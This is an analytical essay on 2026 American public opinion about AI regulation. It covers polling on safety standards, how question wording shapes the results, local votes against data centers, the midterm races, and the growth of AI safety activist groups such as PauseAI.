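Support for regulation is very broad. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the most detailed of that year's polls on the subject, comes from the AI Policy Institute, which promotes government oversight of advanced AI. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. On most policy questions, respondents chose between two approaches instead of approving or disapproving of one.

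The standards option would require companies to take safety and security measures for their most advanced models, including guardrails to keep the models from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. Another option would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred the standards to this ban by 66 to 21 percent, and the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent.

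Together, the three results suggest an order of preference, with standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation a distant third. A pollster could easily report a majority for a ban, since 63 percent chose it when the only alternative was no rules, but 21 percent chose it when standards were also an option. A candidate who campaigned for a ban based on the 63 percent figure could lose two-thirds of those supporters to an opponent who offered testing and guardrails.

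The institute found the same shift over local data centers. Fifty-seven percent would ban one if the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 percent would if the alternative came with guardrails, which in that question included worker retraining as well as safety standards. The institute also reports that 72 percent of Democrats and 76 percent of Republicans accept a local data center with guardrails, but those figures appear to come from a question that offered only a regulated data center or an unregulated one. When people could also reject the data center, 47 percent chose the regulated one.

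The size of the minority that could put pressure on politicians for open access also depends on the question. Only 8 percent chose no regulation over mandatory standards, but 24 percent would rather have companies than the government lead on setting standards, and 22 percent prefer voluntary to required review of the most capable models. To match the other side in switched votes, the 8 percent would need to be nearly ten times as ready to switch as the 78 percent who oppose them. The 24 percent would need to be only about two and a half times as ready as the 62 percent who want government to lead. The industry is therefore in a stronger position when it argues about who runs the testing than when it argues against any testing.

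Democrats and Republicans support AI regulation at similar rates. In the institute's poll, 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans preferred standards to no regulation, and 72 percent of each party supported mandatory safety testing before release. The parties differed more on national security. Republicans were 9 points more likely than Democrats to want federal national-security testing of the most capable models and 11 points more likely to want export controls, while Democrats were 6 points more likely to want the government to lead on standards and to coordinate with allies. A testing law described as protection against foreign adversaries might appeal to Republicans who would be put off by a new regulator.

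Age divides people on AI more than party does. Among voters under 35, 41 percent are more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. Only half of voters under 35 preferred required review of the most capable models to a voluntary process, compared with 65 percent of all voters. Older Americans vote at higher rates, especially in midterms and primaries, so their concern may matter more in elections than in a survey of the whole public.

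Other polls had similar results. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults on September 24–27, 91 percent considered AI guardrails important, according to EconoTimes. In Puck's June poll, 68 percent supported a law that would limit the use of AI to people over 16, and 18 percent opposed it. Half of the supporters, or 34 percent of all voters, supported it strongly.

The AI Policy Institute offered voters three positions on preemption. Sixteen percent would bar states from regulating AI, 50 percent would let states act until Congress passes a federal law, and 20 percent would let states set their own rules indefinitely. The institute adds the last two groups and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. It would be as fair to add the first two and conclude that 66 percent accept federal law replacing state law, now or later. The 50 percent in the middle would decide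 the matter, and they seem to object to overriding state laws without federal rules to replace them. The bargain in the draft House bill from June is somewhere near their position.

### Does the support survive an argument or a cost?

Because respondents give up nothing by approving of a rule, some pollsters include an objection to it in the question. The AI Policy Institute says that its forced choices paired each option with its strongest objection. But the no-regulation option in the central question, as the institute describes it, placed responsibility for illegal activity on users, which is a weak version of the case against regulation. The institute's own introduction includes stronger arguments, that early rules could slow the search for new drugs, keep useful tools from small businesses and give China an advantage. Voters who had just read those arguments might not split 78 to 8.

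In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development, EconoTimes reported. But many people may not see slower development as a drawback. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 56 percent of voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI, and some of them would presumably welcome a delay. Pollsters could test support more rigorously by naming something respondents want, such as a cheaper electricity bill, a medical treatment or a job in the district, and stating how much of it the rule would take away.

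Puck's June poll comes closer to testing persuasion, although it was about construction, not safety rules. The pollsters first asked whether people would support or oppose various projects in their community. Sixty-two percent opposed an AI data center and 27 percent supported one. The pollsters then had people judge six critical claims true or false, such as that data centers use too much water, and rate how convincing they found six arguments in favor. When the pollsters repeated the question, opposition had fallen to 58 percent, with strong opposition down from 44 to 39 percent, and support had risen to 31 percent.

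Four points is a small shift after six arguments for one side. Part of the reason may be that the arguments were weak or that people didn't believe them. The most successful argument was that data centers bring in tax revenue for schools and roads, which 42 percent found convincing. Only 27 percent were convinced by the claim that the worry about water rests on a mathematical error. The test also had no comparison group that answered twice without reading anything, so some of the four points may come from being asked twice. People also saw the critical claims first, which may have hardened their opinions before they saw the favorable ones.

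A change in wording affected opposition more than all six arguments did. Among the same voters, 53 percent opposed a data center "to power digital services", such as online searches and video streaming, 9 points fewer than opposed the one for AI. Opponents of a project may gain support by calling it an AI data center.

These results may not carry over to safety regulation. Opposition to a nearby building rests on things people can picture, so they may hold on to it more firmly than to a view on testing models before release. Puck's test doesn't show that support for safety standards would survive a well-funded advertising campaign equally well.

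### Who paid for the polls, and how much do respondents know?

The AI Policy Institute favors regulation, and its poll found that voters do too. The group publishes its full results and question wording, and its choice questions are better than the simple approval questions many advocacy groups use. Its preference for regulation shows more in which questions it asked and how it described the options. In the main question, the safer-sounding option mentioned bioweapons and loss of human control, and few people would want to vote against preventing those.

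The sample is also weaker than its size suggests. The institute recruited people from volunteer online panels, then weighted the answers to match the electorate on age, education, past vote and other traits. The reported margin of error, 4.2 points either way, is about what a simple random sample of 540 people would have. Pew invites households drawn at random from postal addresses, though it too depends on who agrees to take part, and only 3 percent of the people it originally sought answer a given survey. These weaknesses matter a great deal when measuring a group of 1 or 2 percent, though not much for a result of 78 to 8.

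People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, particularly if they haven't thought about the issue. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The institute's highest figures all come from agree-or-disagree questions. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 84 percent that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 percent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent on the eight questions that asked about federal oversight in other formats.

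Some of that gap probably comes from the subject rather than the format, because an off switch is easy to like. Two closely related questions support this explanation. Sixty-five percent supported a formal review process before release when pollsters asked about it alone, and support was no lower when people had to choose, with 68 percent preferring a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach. The off-switch question specified no mechanism, so it can't show whether those 86 percent would back any particular law.

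Voters also know little about AI. In Puck's poll, 54 percent said they rarely or never used it, and 20 percent couldn't say whether it would do humanity more good or harm. Converse would have expected many of them to answer at random, but random answers can't explain the 78 percent support for mandatory standards (14 percent were unsure). If only 30 percent of voters had settled opinions and the rest picked a side at random, no proposal could get more than 65 percent (all of the settled 30 plus half of the remaining 70).

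People without a settled view must therefore lean the same way, toward the option that sounds careful. That lean may be stable but shallow. Someone can prefer safety standards in every poll and never think about them in between. Legislators are glad to agree with such people but risk little by opposing them.

### What the polls can show about switching

Opinion polls, including those by the AI Policy Institute and Quinnipiac, measure which side of an argument the public is on but provide almost no evidence about vote switching. The institute's report has no question on vote choice. It found that 74 percent of respondents expect AI to become a more important political issue, but this doesn't show whether AI would affect their own votes. The AP-NORC and Gallup questions mention voting, but they rely on people's own ratings of what matters to them. In Leeper and Robison's work, such ratings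 were a poor guide to how much an issue counted when people chose between candidates.

Voters can't switch candidates over AI unless they think the candidates differ on it, and in July most people didn't side with either party on the issue. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, while 23 percent agreed with the Republicans and 22 percent with the Democrats. Among the twelve issues Pew asked about, the next-highest share for "neither" was 33 percent, on the budget deficit. Pew's detailed figures show that 17 percent strongly agreed with one party or the other on AI, compared with 47 percent on abortion.

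Question format affects these answers too. In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51 percent said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said the Republicans, which leaves almost nobody undecided. Pressed to choose, most people probably fell back on the party they already supported. The 13 percent of Republicans who picked the Democrats are about as close as the poll comes to identifying possible crossover voters, but people who prefer the other party on AI may have many other reasons to keep voting for their own.

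Half of the public agrees with neither party on AI. This may mean that loyalties on the issue are open and that the first party to take a clear position could win people over. It may equally mean that most people don't know where the parties stand, which is a fair description of 2026, when both parties were divided. Either way, the existing party coalitions give voters little reason to change sides over AI until one candidate makes the difference obvious.

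The voters most likely to defect over any issue are those already disappointed with their party. Kiley and colleagues found in the fall that about a quarter of people who voted for Trump in 2024 had an unfavorable view of the Republican Party. Of that group, 49 percent still planned to vote for a Republican for the House, 12 percent planned to vote for a Democrat, and 39 percent were unsure or preferred someone else. Among Harris voters who disliked the Democratic Party, 73 percent were staying with it. Based on these numbers, a campaign trying to move voters over AI should start with disaffected Republicans. But they are also unlikely to vote, since only 36 percent of them said that it really mattered which party won Congress. AI would also have to compete with Trump for their attention, since 63 percent of all registered voters said that he was a factor in their vote.

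A pollster could measure the potential bloc more directly by adapting Gallup's abortion question to ask whether people would vote only for a candidate who shares their views on AI. If 3 percent of a sample of 1,000 said yes, the margin of error would be about one point either way, so the poll could distinguish a small bloc from none. People would exaggerate, as they no doubt do about abortion, but their answers could at least be compared with many years of abortion figures.

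An experiment would be better but much harder to do. Researchers could show everyone the same race, with a candidate from each party, and vary only whether the candidate from the respondent's own party supports or opposes mandatory testing. In an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, 500 would see each version, and chance alone could move the difference between them by about six points in either direction. That could hide a bloc of 3 percent, which a politician would need to worry about. Cutting the margin to a point and a half would take around 8,500 people for each version, or fewer if researchers had everyone judge several races, as Leeper and Robison did. They would also have to ask beforehand whether each person supported testing, because otherwise supporters who left the candidate and opponents who came back would cancel out.

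Of the 2026 polls, Pew's October survey came closest to linking AI to judgments of particular politicians, by asking about data centers. Kiley and colleagues report that 61 percent of registered voters dislike elected officials who support building them in their area, while 8 percent like such officials. Among Republican voters, the figures were 44 percent and 14 percent. Voters who dislike an official over a data center may still not vote for the other party, and the dislike is especially unlikely to change the votes of the many Democrats who would be judging a Republican they never planned to support.

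## Did voters break with their party over data centers in 2026?

Voters rejected data centers almost everywhere they could vote on them directly in 2026, but few seem to have left their party over the issue. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, and the side that wanted restrictions won 40. Exit polls found that most Republicans didn't want a data center in their community, yet they voted mainly for Republican candidates.

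### What people voted on

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that Defiance, Sunbury and other Ohio cities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville, Urbana and a few others banned them outright. A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois measures were advisory questions, whose results don't bind officials.

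Counts of the 2026 data center measures differ. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a lobbying firm's tracker, listed 41 on November 3 and six earlier in the year. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gave the same total and reported that 46 of them went against development. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 on November 3 alone, perhaps because it included nine whose ballot language never used the words "data center". The side favoring restrictions lost only once in that count too.

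Most of the measures were decided by wide margins. Lundry put the median share for restriction at about 77 percent, and restriction won 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. Support varied with the type of measure.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory question on whether residents want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
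| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium (temporary halt), all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a size or power limit | 14 | 71% |
| Rule on procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions on tax breaks and passed with 87 percent.

Lundry's explanation is that people vote against a data center they can picture. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers. About 80 percent of voters overturned the rezonings, even though the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer. Procedural rules drew much less support. In Grove City, Ohio, 55 percent voted to require public votes on big developments. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, only 53 percent voted to adopt zoning, the township's one way to influence a data center planned at an old power plant.

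The one restriction that voters rejected was also procedural. In Harwood, North Dakota, about three-quarters of the 430 voters opposed a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The ballot language didn't mention data centers, so some of those voters may have just disliked red tape.

People's habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes can't explain the landslides. In 13 of Lundry's measures a "yes" vote meant allowing a data center, and the data center lost all 13. A bigger reason for caution is that the towns were not a random sample. Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*, found in September that 31 of the 38 measures then scheduled for the year had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions, so towns where opponents were numerous and organized were more likely to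 hold a vote. Still, opposition extended well beyond those towns. Trapnell cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, reports how many Ohio communities had adopted moratoriums before the election.

### Why a ballot measure doesn't test party loyalty

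A Republican in Granville could vote to ban data centers and still vote for every Republican on the same ballot. In a race between candidates, she can't vote on data centers separately from taxes, abortion, immigration and everything else. In experiments by Mummolo and colleagues, the average voter stayed with their party's candidate even when disagreeing with the candidate on three important issues, and data centers are usually only one disagreement.

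Ballot measures also give mild and strong preferences equal weight. Suppose 770 of a town's 1,000 voters favor a ban, but only 30 of them would reject a candidate over it. The ban passes by 540 votes, while a council member who opposed it loses only 30. A landslide on a ballot measure is therefore good evidence of what the majority wants, but poor evidence of how many people would switch candidates over the issue.

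The petitions are better evidence of intensity, because somebody has to collect the signatures, but they don't take many people. McCauley reported that in Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force each of two December votes on bonds for data center projects, one of which authorized up to $50 billion.

### Officials who lost their seats

Recall elections, in which voters decide whether to remove an official before the term ends, come closer to single-issue voting. In Independence, Missouri, 68 percent of voters chose to recall a councilman over his approval of an AI data center, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Missouri City Overwhelmingly Vote to Recall Councilman* (2026). He had supported tax breaks for the project, and he objected that disagreement over one issue shouldn't be enough to unseat him, according to Tom's Hardware's *Almost 70% of voters in Missouri city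 vote to recall council member*.

On November 3, voters in Piqua, Ohio, recalled three city commissioners and prohibited data centers (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). Piqua has about 20,000 people, and Meta plans a $1 billion data center there. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the three as the mayor and two commissioners who had backed the project.

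These cases were exceptional. Ballotpedia (2026), an online encyclopedia of American elections, identified 33 recall efforts related to data centers in the first half of the year, but starting a recall is much easier than finishing one. In San Angelo, Texas, the city clerk ruled that a petition against a councilman was insufficient, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Anti-Data Center Group Fails to Recall Councilman Joe Self* (2026). *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026) reported that Michigan residents also struggled to get recalls onto the ballot. Town leaders there said that they had no power to stop data centers anyway.

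A recall also lets voters remove a council member over one decision without endorsing the other party's program, which is the hardest part of crossover voting. The recalls are still a real threat to local officials, who face small electorates and decide on data centers directly, but much less of a threat to members of Congress.

### The Senate races in Ohio and Texas

In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown beat Republican senator Jon Husted by about five points after running ads that called him "the face of data centers in Ohio". In August, according to Lundry, a memo from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, reportedly described data centers as a heavy burden on Husted's campaign. PBS News reported that the committee later called them a sleeper issue for the whole election and blamed the technology industry's "toxic brand".

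In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites an estimate that the exemption will cost the state close to $3.3 billion. She cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide campaign.

The Texas governor's race shows why an issue can be prominent without giving voters much of a choice. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat, promised a moratorium, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data center permits. They still disagreed about how long a halt should last and what should follow it, but a Republican who wanted construction to stop no longer had an obvious reason to leave Abbott. Abbott lost anyway. Voters may not have believed him, may have objected to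 his earlier support for the industry, or may have had reasons unrelated to data centers.

### What the exit polls found

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Lundry reports that 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans opposed having a data center in their community. Overall opposition was 76 percent, the same as in NBC's exit poll.

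CBS also found that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats, and that most Republicans opposed them but still voted predominantly Republican. The first pattern would appear even if nobody had switched parties, so it does not show that the issue won votes for Democrats. Suppose 1,000 voters include 360 Democrats, 340 Republicans and 300 independents, a plausible mix. Applying the CBS percentages gives about 758 opponents, made up of 313 Democrats, 211 Republicans and 234 independents. If all Democrats and Republicans vote for their own party and the independents split evenly, 57 percent of opponents vote Democratic, compared with 33 percent of the other voters.

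The same numbers are also consistent with a small bloc of voters switching parties. If one in twenty of the 211 Republican opponents had switched to the Democrat, the gap between the candidates would have moved by about two points. That could decide a close race, and CBS would still be right that Republicans voted predominantly Republican. If Ohio's electorate resembled this one, about one in eight would have had to switch to account for all of Brown's five-point margin.

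A more useful comparison would be between Republicans who opposed a local data center and Republicans who didn't. If the first group voted against their party much more often, the issue might have influenced their votes. CBS News (2026) reported that data center opponents in Ohio voted for Brown, but he also led among independents, younger voters and people who rated the economy badly, and these groups overlap.

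What voters say influenced them depends heavily on how the question is worded. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent said that AI and data centers had played a major or even crucial part in their choice of congressional candidate. But 90 percent said the same of government corruption and 89 percent of the cost of living, so most voters must have named more than one factor. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called AI data centers "crucial".

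Just before the election, the polling firm TrueDot.ai tested the effect of question wording in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters. It asked a randomly assigned half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only the people who said yes how much. Of everyone in the second half, 33 percent said data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and would presumably have welcomed a low number, but random assignment makes the 24-point gap hard to dismiss.

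### What else could explain the results

Democrats who took hard lines on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), but a national swing against President Trump's party would have helped them whatever they said about data centers. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) described most voters as exhausted and exasperated by the president.

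A comparison among Democrats partly separates the two effects. Those who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to an analysis cited in Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Campaign operatives in both parties had also told the *New York Post* that the message was performing poorly. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centers, still argues that the issue mattered. It says Democrats couldn't stand out by attacking data centers because Republican candidates had also turned against them. Campaigns may also have used the message in harder races, which would make it look less effective than it was. Neither explanation is evidence that voters crossed party lines over data centers.

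Electricity prices may account for much of the anger. In the TrueDot survey, 23 percent named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers, more than any other concern. Lundry calls 2026 an affordability election in which data centers were the part voters could see and vote against. This plausibly explains why people who rank the cost of living first might reject a data center four to one. However, the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reported polling in April suggesting that people cared more about how a data center would affect life in their community than about electricity prices.

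Opposition to data centers looks like familiar land-use politics, in which residents oppose highways, landfills and apartment blocks near their homes. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on building data centers nationally, while 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent opposed them in their own town. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, connects the current fights to a much older struggle by Black environmental activists over who lives with industrial pollution and who gets a say in where it goes. One recent example is the campaign in Memphis against a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

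Land use alone can't explain how fast opinion changed, though. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* reports that support for building data centers locally fell from 51 percent in March 2025 to about 25 percent in April 2026. Attitudes toward local nuisances like noise don't normally change that quickly. Rising electricity bills, a construction boom and growing unease about AI could all have contributed. Some of the opposition does seem to be about AI itself, since it rose in Puck's June poll when the building was called an AI data center.

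### Will the parties absorb the issue?

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues in the essay *Seductive Salience* that AI politics will follow existing politics. If he is right, as AI gets more attention, parties will fit it into disputes they already have, and voters will mostly take their party's view rather than form a new coalition that cares about AI above all else.

The data center polls offer him some support. E&E News reported that half of adults supported a generic plan to build more data centers, including 61 percent of Trump voters and 49 percent of Harris voters, and that support was lower when the question mentioned Trump. After the election, the advocacy group Climate Power cited a Hart Research exit poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained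 edge*, 2026). Climate Power wants Democrats to campaign on the issue, so the figure deserves some skepticism. Still, the advantage is large, given that half of adults told Pew in July that they agreed with neither party on AI, a broader subject than data centers.

Republicans are divided enough to complicate Leicht's argument. In a May poll by Napolitan News (2026), 60 percent of Republicans favored a local data center after reading a simple description of what data centers do, compared with 39 percent of Democrats. A later Politico/Public First poll found that 33 percent of Trump voters and 53 percent of Harris voters opposed one within three miles of their home, according to Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*. By November, 62 percent of Republicans and 87 percent of Democrats were opposed. Overall opposition differs greatly among these polls, probably because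 of both the wording and the passage of time, but the gap between the parties is always 20 to 25 points, with Democrats more hostile.

Sanders and Schneier expect a different division, between populists and institutionalists. Populists in either party distrust large companies and the officials who deal with them, while institutionalists are more willing to work through both. The local results fit this idea well. Voters in Wilmington overruled their council even after the project had apparently died, and in the TrueDot survey 28 percent said "politicians aren't listening" affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited the facilities. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was already voicing concern about data centers and electricity rates when Fortune (2025) reported that some observers saw a possible populist wedge issue for 2026.

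In the races for Congress and governor, however, populists in the two parties did not visibly vote together. Angry Republicans could reject a data center and still vote for a Republican who had sided with the industry. The divide that Sanders and Schneier describe may therefore matter more in primaries, where voters can choose a populist without leaving their party.

The third view is that AI cuts across both parties and that neither will come to own the issue. Ramakrishnan and Sanders reported that about six in ten Americans wanted to limit the number of new data centers, including most Democrats and most Republicans. According to PBS News, governors in both parties have toughened their rules or withdrawn tax breaks despite the Trump administration's push to build. Of the three views, this one describes public opinion most accurately. It is less accurate as a forecast of votes, because agreeing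 on data centers did not lead many Republicans and Democrats to vote alike.

If the parties take opposite sides on data centers, most people who would vote on AI alone will end up in the party that agrees with them. They will have no need to cross over, and politicians on their side may take them for granted. If both parties turn against data centers, these voters will get their policy but have no one to vote against. They have the most influence while each party is divided and individual candidates plainly differ, as was roughly the case in 2026.

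### Early positions for 2028

The 2028 presidential race will test these views on a larger electorate, but there is little early evidence. Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania and a possible presidential candidate, told voters in 2026 that they didn't want "irresponsible, burdensome, reckless" AI data centers in their communities, OPB reported. That wording would still allow him to support a data center that pays for its own power. Trump has said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one, because of the jobs and taxes. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman then running for governor of Florida, opposed a yearlong moratorium.

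If presidential candidates keep to these positions, Democrats will run against reckless construction and Republicans will defend growth, as Leicht forecast. If a Republican candidate sided with Hawley instead, the party's primaries would show better than the midterms whether Republican voters care enough about data centers to choose a candidate over the issue. The Senate committee's complaint about the industry's brand suggests that some Republican strategists would welcome more distance from the industry.

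By 2028 voters will also be able to judge what the new governors did. Hinojosa's moratorium would last until Texas passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, which it could do in the legislative session that ends in mid-2027. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, and Hannah Pingree in Maine have also called for a pause. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. If construction stops, some communities will lose jobs or tax revenue they were expecting, and the open-access side could find voters there with a concrete grievance.

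### Do people who oppose the buildings also want rules on models?

No measure on the November ballots dealt with testing AI models, auditing developers or reporting incidents. The best clues are the reasons people gave for opposing data centers. In the TrueDot survey, 15 percent named harms from AI as their main worry, the same share that named strain on the electricity grid. In Puck's poll, 62 percent opposed an AI data center, and the AI label accounted for 9 of those points, or about one-seventh of the opposition. These rough figures measure different things, but both suggest that AI itself is the main concern for only a small part of the opposition.

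The larger part could be satisfied without any safety regulation. Some states are already trying to make data centers pay for their own electricity supply, limit their water use and win local support before getting a permit. A resident angry about her electricity bill might have no further complaint once the company paid for its power, even though no new law would apply to the models running in the data center. The laws Hinojosa wants before construction resumes don't concern models either.

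Safety regulation also consists largely of procedures, the kind of restriction that did worst on the November ballots. Many safety advocates want something close to an independent review before advanced models are approved, and Harwood voters rejected such reviews for industrial projects three to one. The comparison is imperfect because the vote involved 430 people in one town and the rule didn't mention AI. The AI Policy Institute's polls also found large majorities for testing when the question named bioweapons and loss of control. Safety advocates who want voters to pass such rules would probably do better to name the danger on the ballot than to describe the review process.

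Whether voters connect data centers to AI models may depend more on politicians than on residents. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", Stanciuc reported. He has an obvious interest in leading such a revolt, but politicians like him could turn opposition to construction into a wider cause by telling voters that the same companies and the same issue are involved.

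Preemption might be the easiest place to start, because many opponents of data centers are already angry about who gets to decide. In the Napolitan poll, 67 percent wanted state or local governments to regulate and license data centers, while 25 percent wanted the federal government to do it. A member of Congress who voted to override state AI laws could be accused, like the commissioners in Piqua, of taking a decision away from the people it affected. Opponents would need some persuading, because the draft House bill from June targets state laws on developing models, not a town's power to refuse a data center.

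## Is an organized movement to restrict AI forming?

A movement to restrict AI is forming, but it has few committed members of its own. The groups most worried about advanced models are small and short of money. Unions and other established groups that share some of their aims can have far more members, but those members joined for other reasons. Opponents of data centers have removed a handful of local officials, but no membership group has visibly used the AI issue to decide a larger race.

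### Groups that fear a catastrophe

PauseAI wants an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful general-purpose AI until people know how to keep it under control. Joep Meindertsma started the group in 2023 with a Discord server. By mid-2026 it had branches in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes's post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. The group had spent less than $600,000 in three years and had enough money to last until October. The French branch, the first to support itself, had more than a hundred paying members. Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive and the post was an appeal for donations, so he and da Rui had reason to stress the group's achievements and its lack of money.

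They argue that politicians have heard good arguments about AI risk but see few voters who would reward them for acting. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at a conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support. An Australian volunteer, replying to the post, recalled a legislator's staff claiming that no constituent had ever raised AI with them.

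PauseAI is trying to supply those constituents. Its Activoice tool lets a supporter send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes believe that a large volume of messages shows politicians how many people care. On Hill's reasoning about costly signals, though, such an email is weak evidence of concern, because someone who barely cares can send one. In France, PauseAI also asked candidates in local elections to sign AI safety pledges. Da Rui and Fournes report national press coverage of the pledges but no effect on votes.

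PauseAI US, a separate organization, had three employees in mid-2026. One of them said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts. ControlAI relies more on briefing legislators directly, and more than a hundred British parliamentarians have publicly backed its campaign. The Future of Life Institute, best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, works largely through alliances. One of its co-founders, Anthony Aguirre, also helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations. The coalition's projects include coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems and testing messages. They do not include endorsing candidates or getting voters to the polls.

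Humans in Control has the most explicit electoral plan. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 to make AI safeguards a meaningful issue in the 2028 presidential election. In August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as executive director. Paid staff train volunteers who recruit their own teams, starting in states likely to hold early presidential primaries. The volunteers will attend campaign events and ask candidates from both parties what they would do about AI. The group has a legal arm that can pay for work aimed at candidates, but so far it has mostly recruited and trained volunteers.

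### What the September warnings changed

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Lichtenberg thought this warning differed in how widely it spread and in the political climate at the time. Within days, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

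Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British branch, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). Joseph Miller, the branch's director, told Foot that only two people had come to its first protest in 2023. Turnout was already growing before the resignation. A protest in the summer of 2025 drew a few dozen people, and a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in February 2026 had about 300 at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. One organizer counted 500 over the day, including a discussion afterwards.

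About 1,000 people attended a PauseAI rally on November 21, Jordan Mills (2026) reported in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Crowd estimates are rough, but turnout seems to have tripled since February. Still, if the "tens of thousands" of new sign-ups means at least 20,000, no more than one new supporter in twenty came to the rally. Most of the others had given PauseAI an email address and perhaps nothing more.

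In the United States, several climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions launched a nonprofit called Irreplaceable in August. To recruit for a protest, the group quoted warnings about AI from Hubinger, Coxon and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI on its sign-up page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Supporters rallied in 50 cities and on college campuses on October 20, but only about two dozen gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

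The attention did not solve the groups' money problems. In late November, Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that they were still very underfunded and called for more money to reach them within weeks. Gates had founded one of the groups and was hardly neutral, but PauseAI's reported budgets fit that description. The same week, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities wanted AI developed more carefully, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

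### Parents, unions, artists, churches and neighbors

The widest alliance for restricting AI consists of the organizations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which favors keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America, ControlAI and PauseAI. Few other causes could attract all of them, but an endorsement requires little of an organization and doesn't commit its members to anything.

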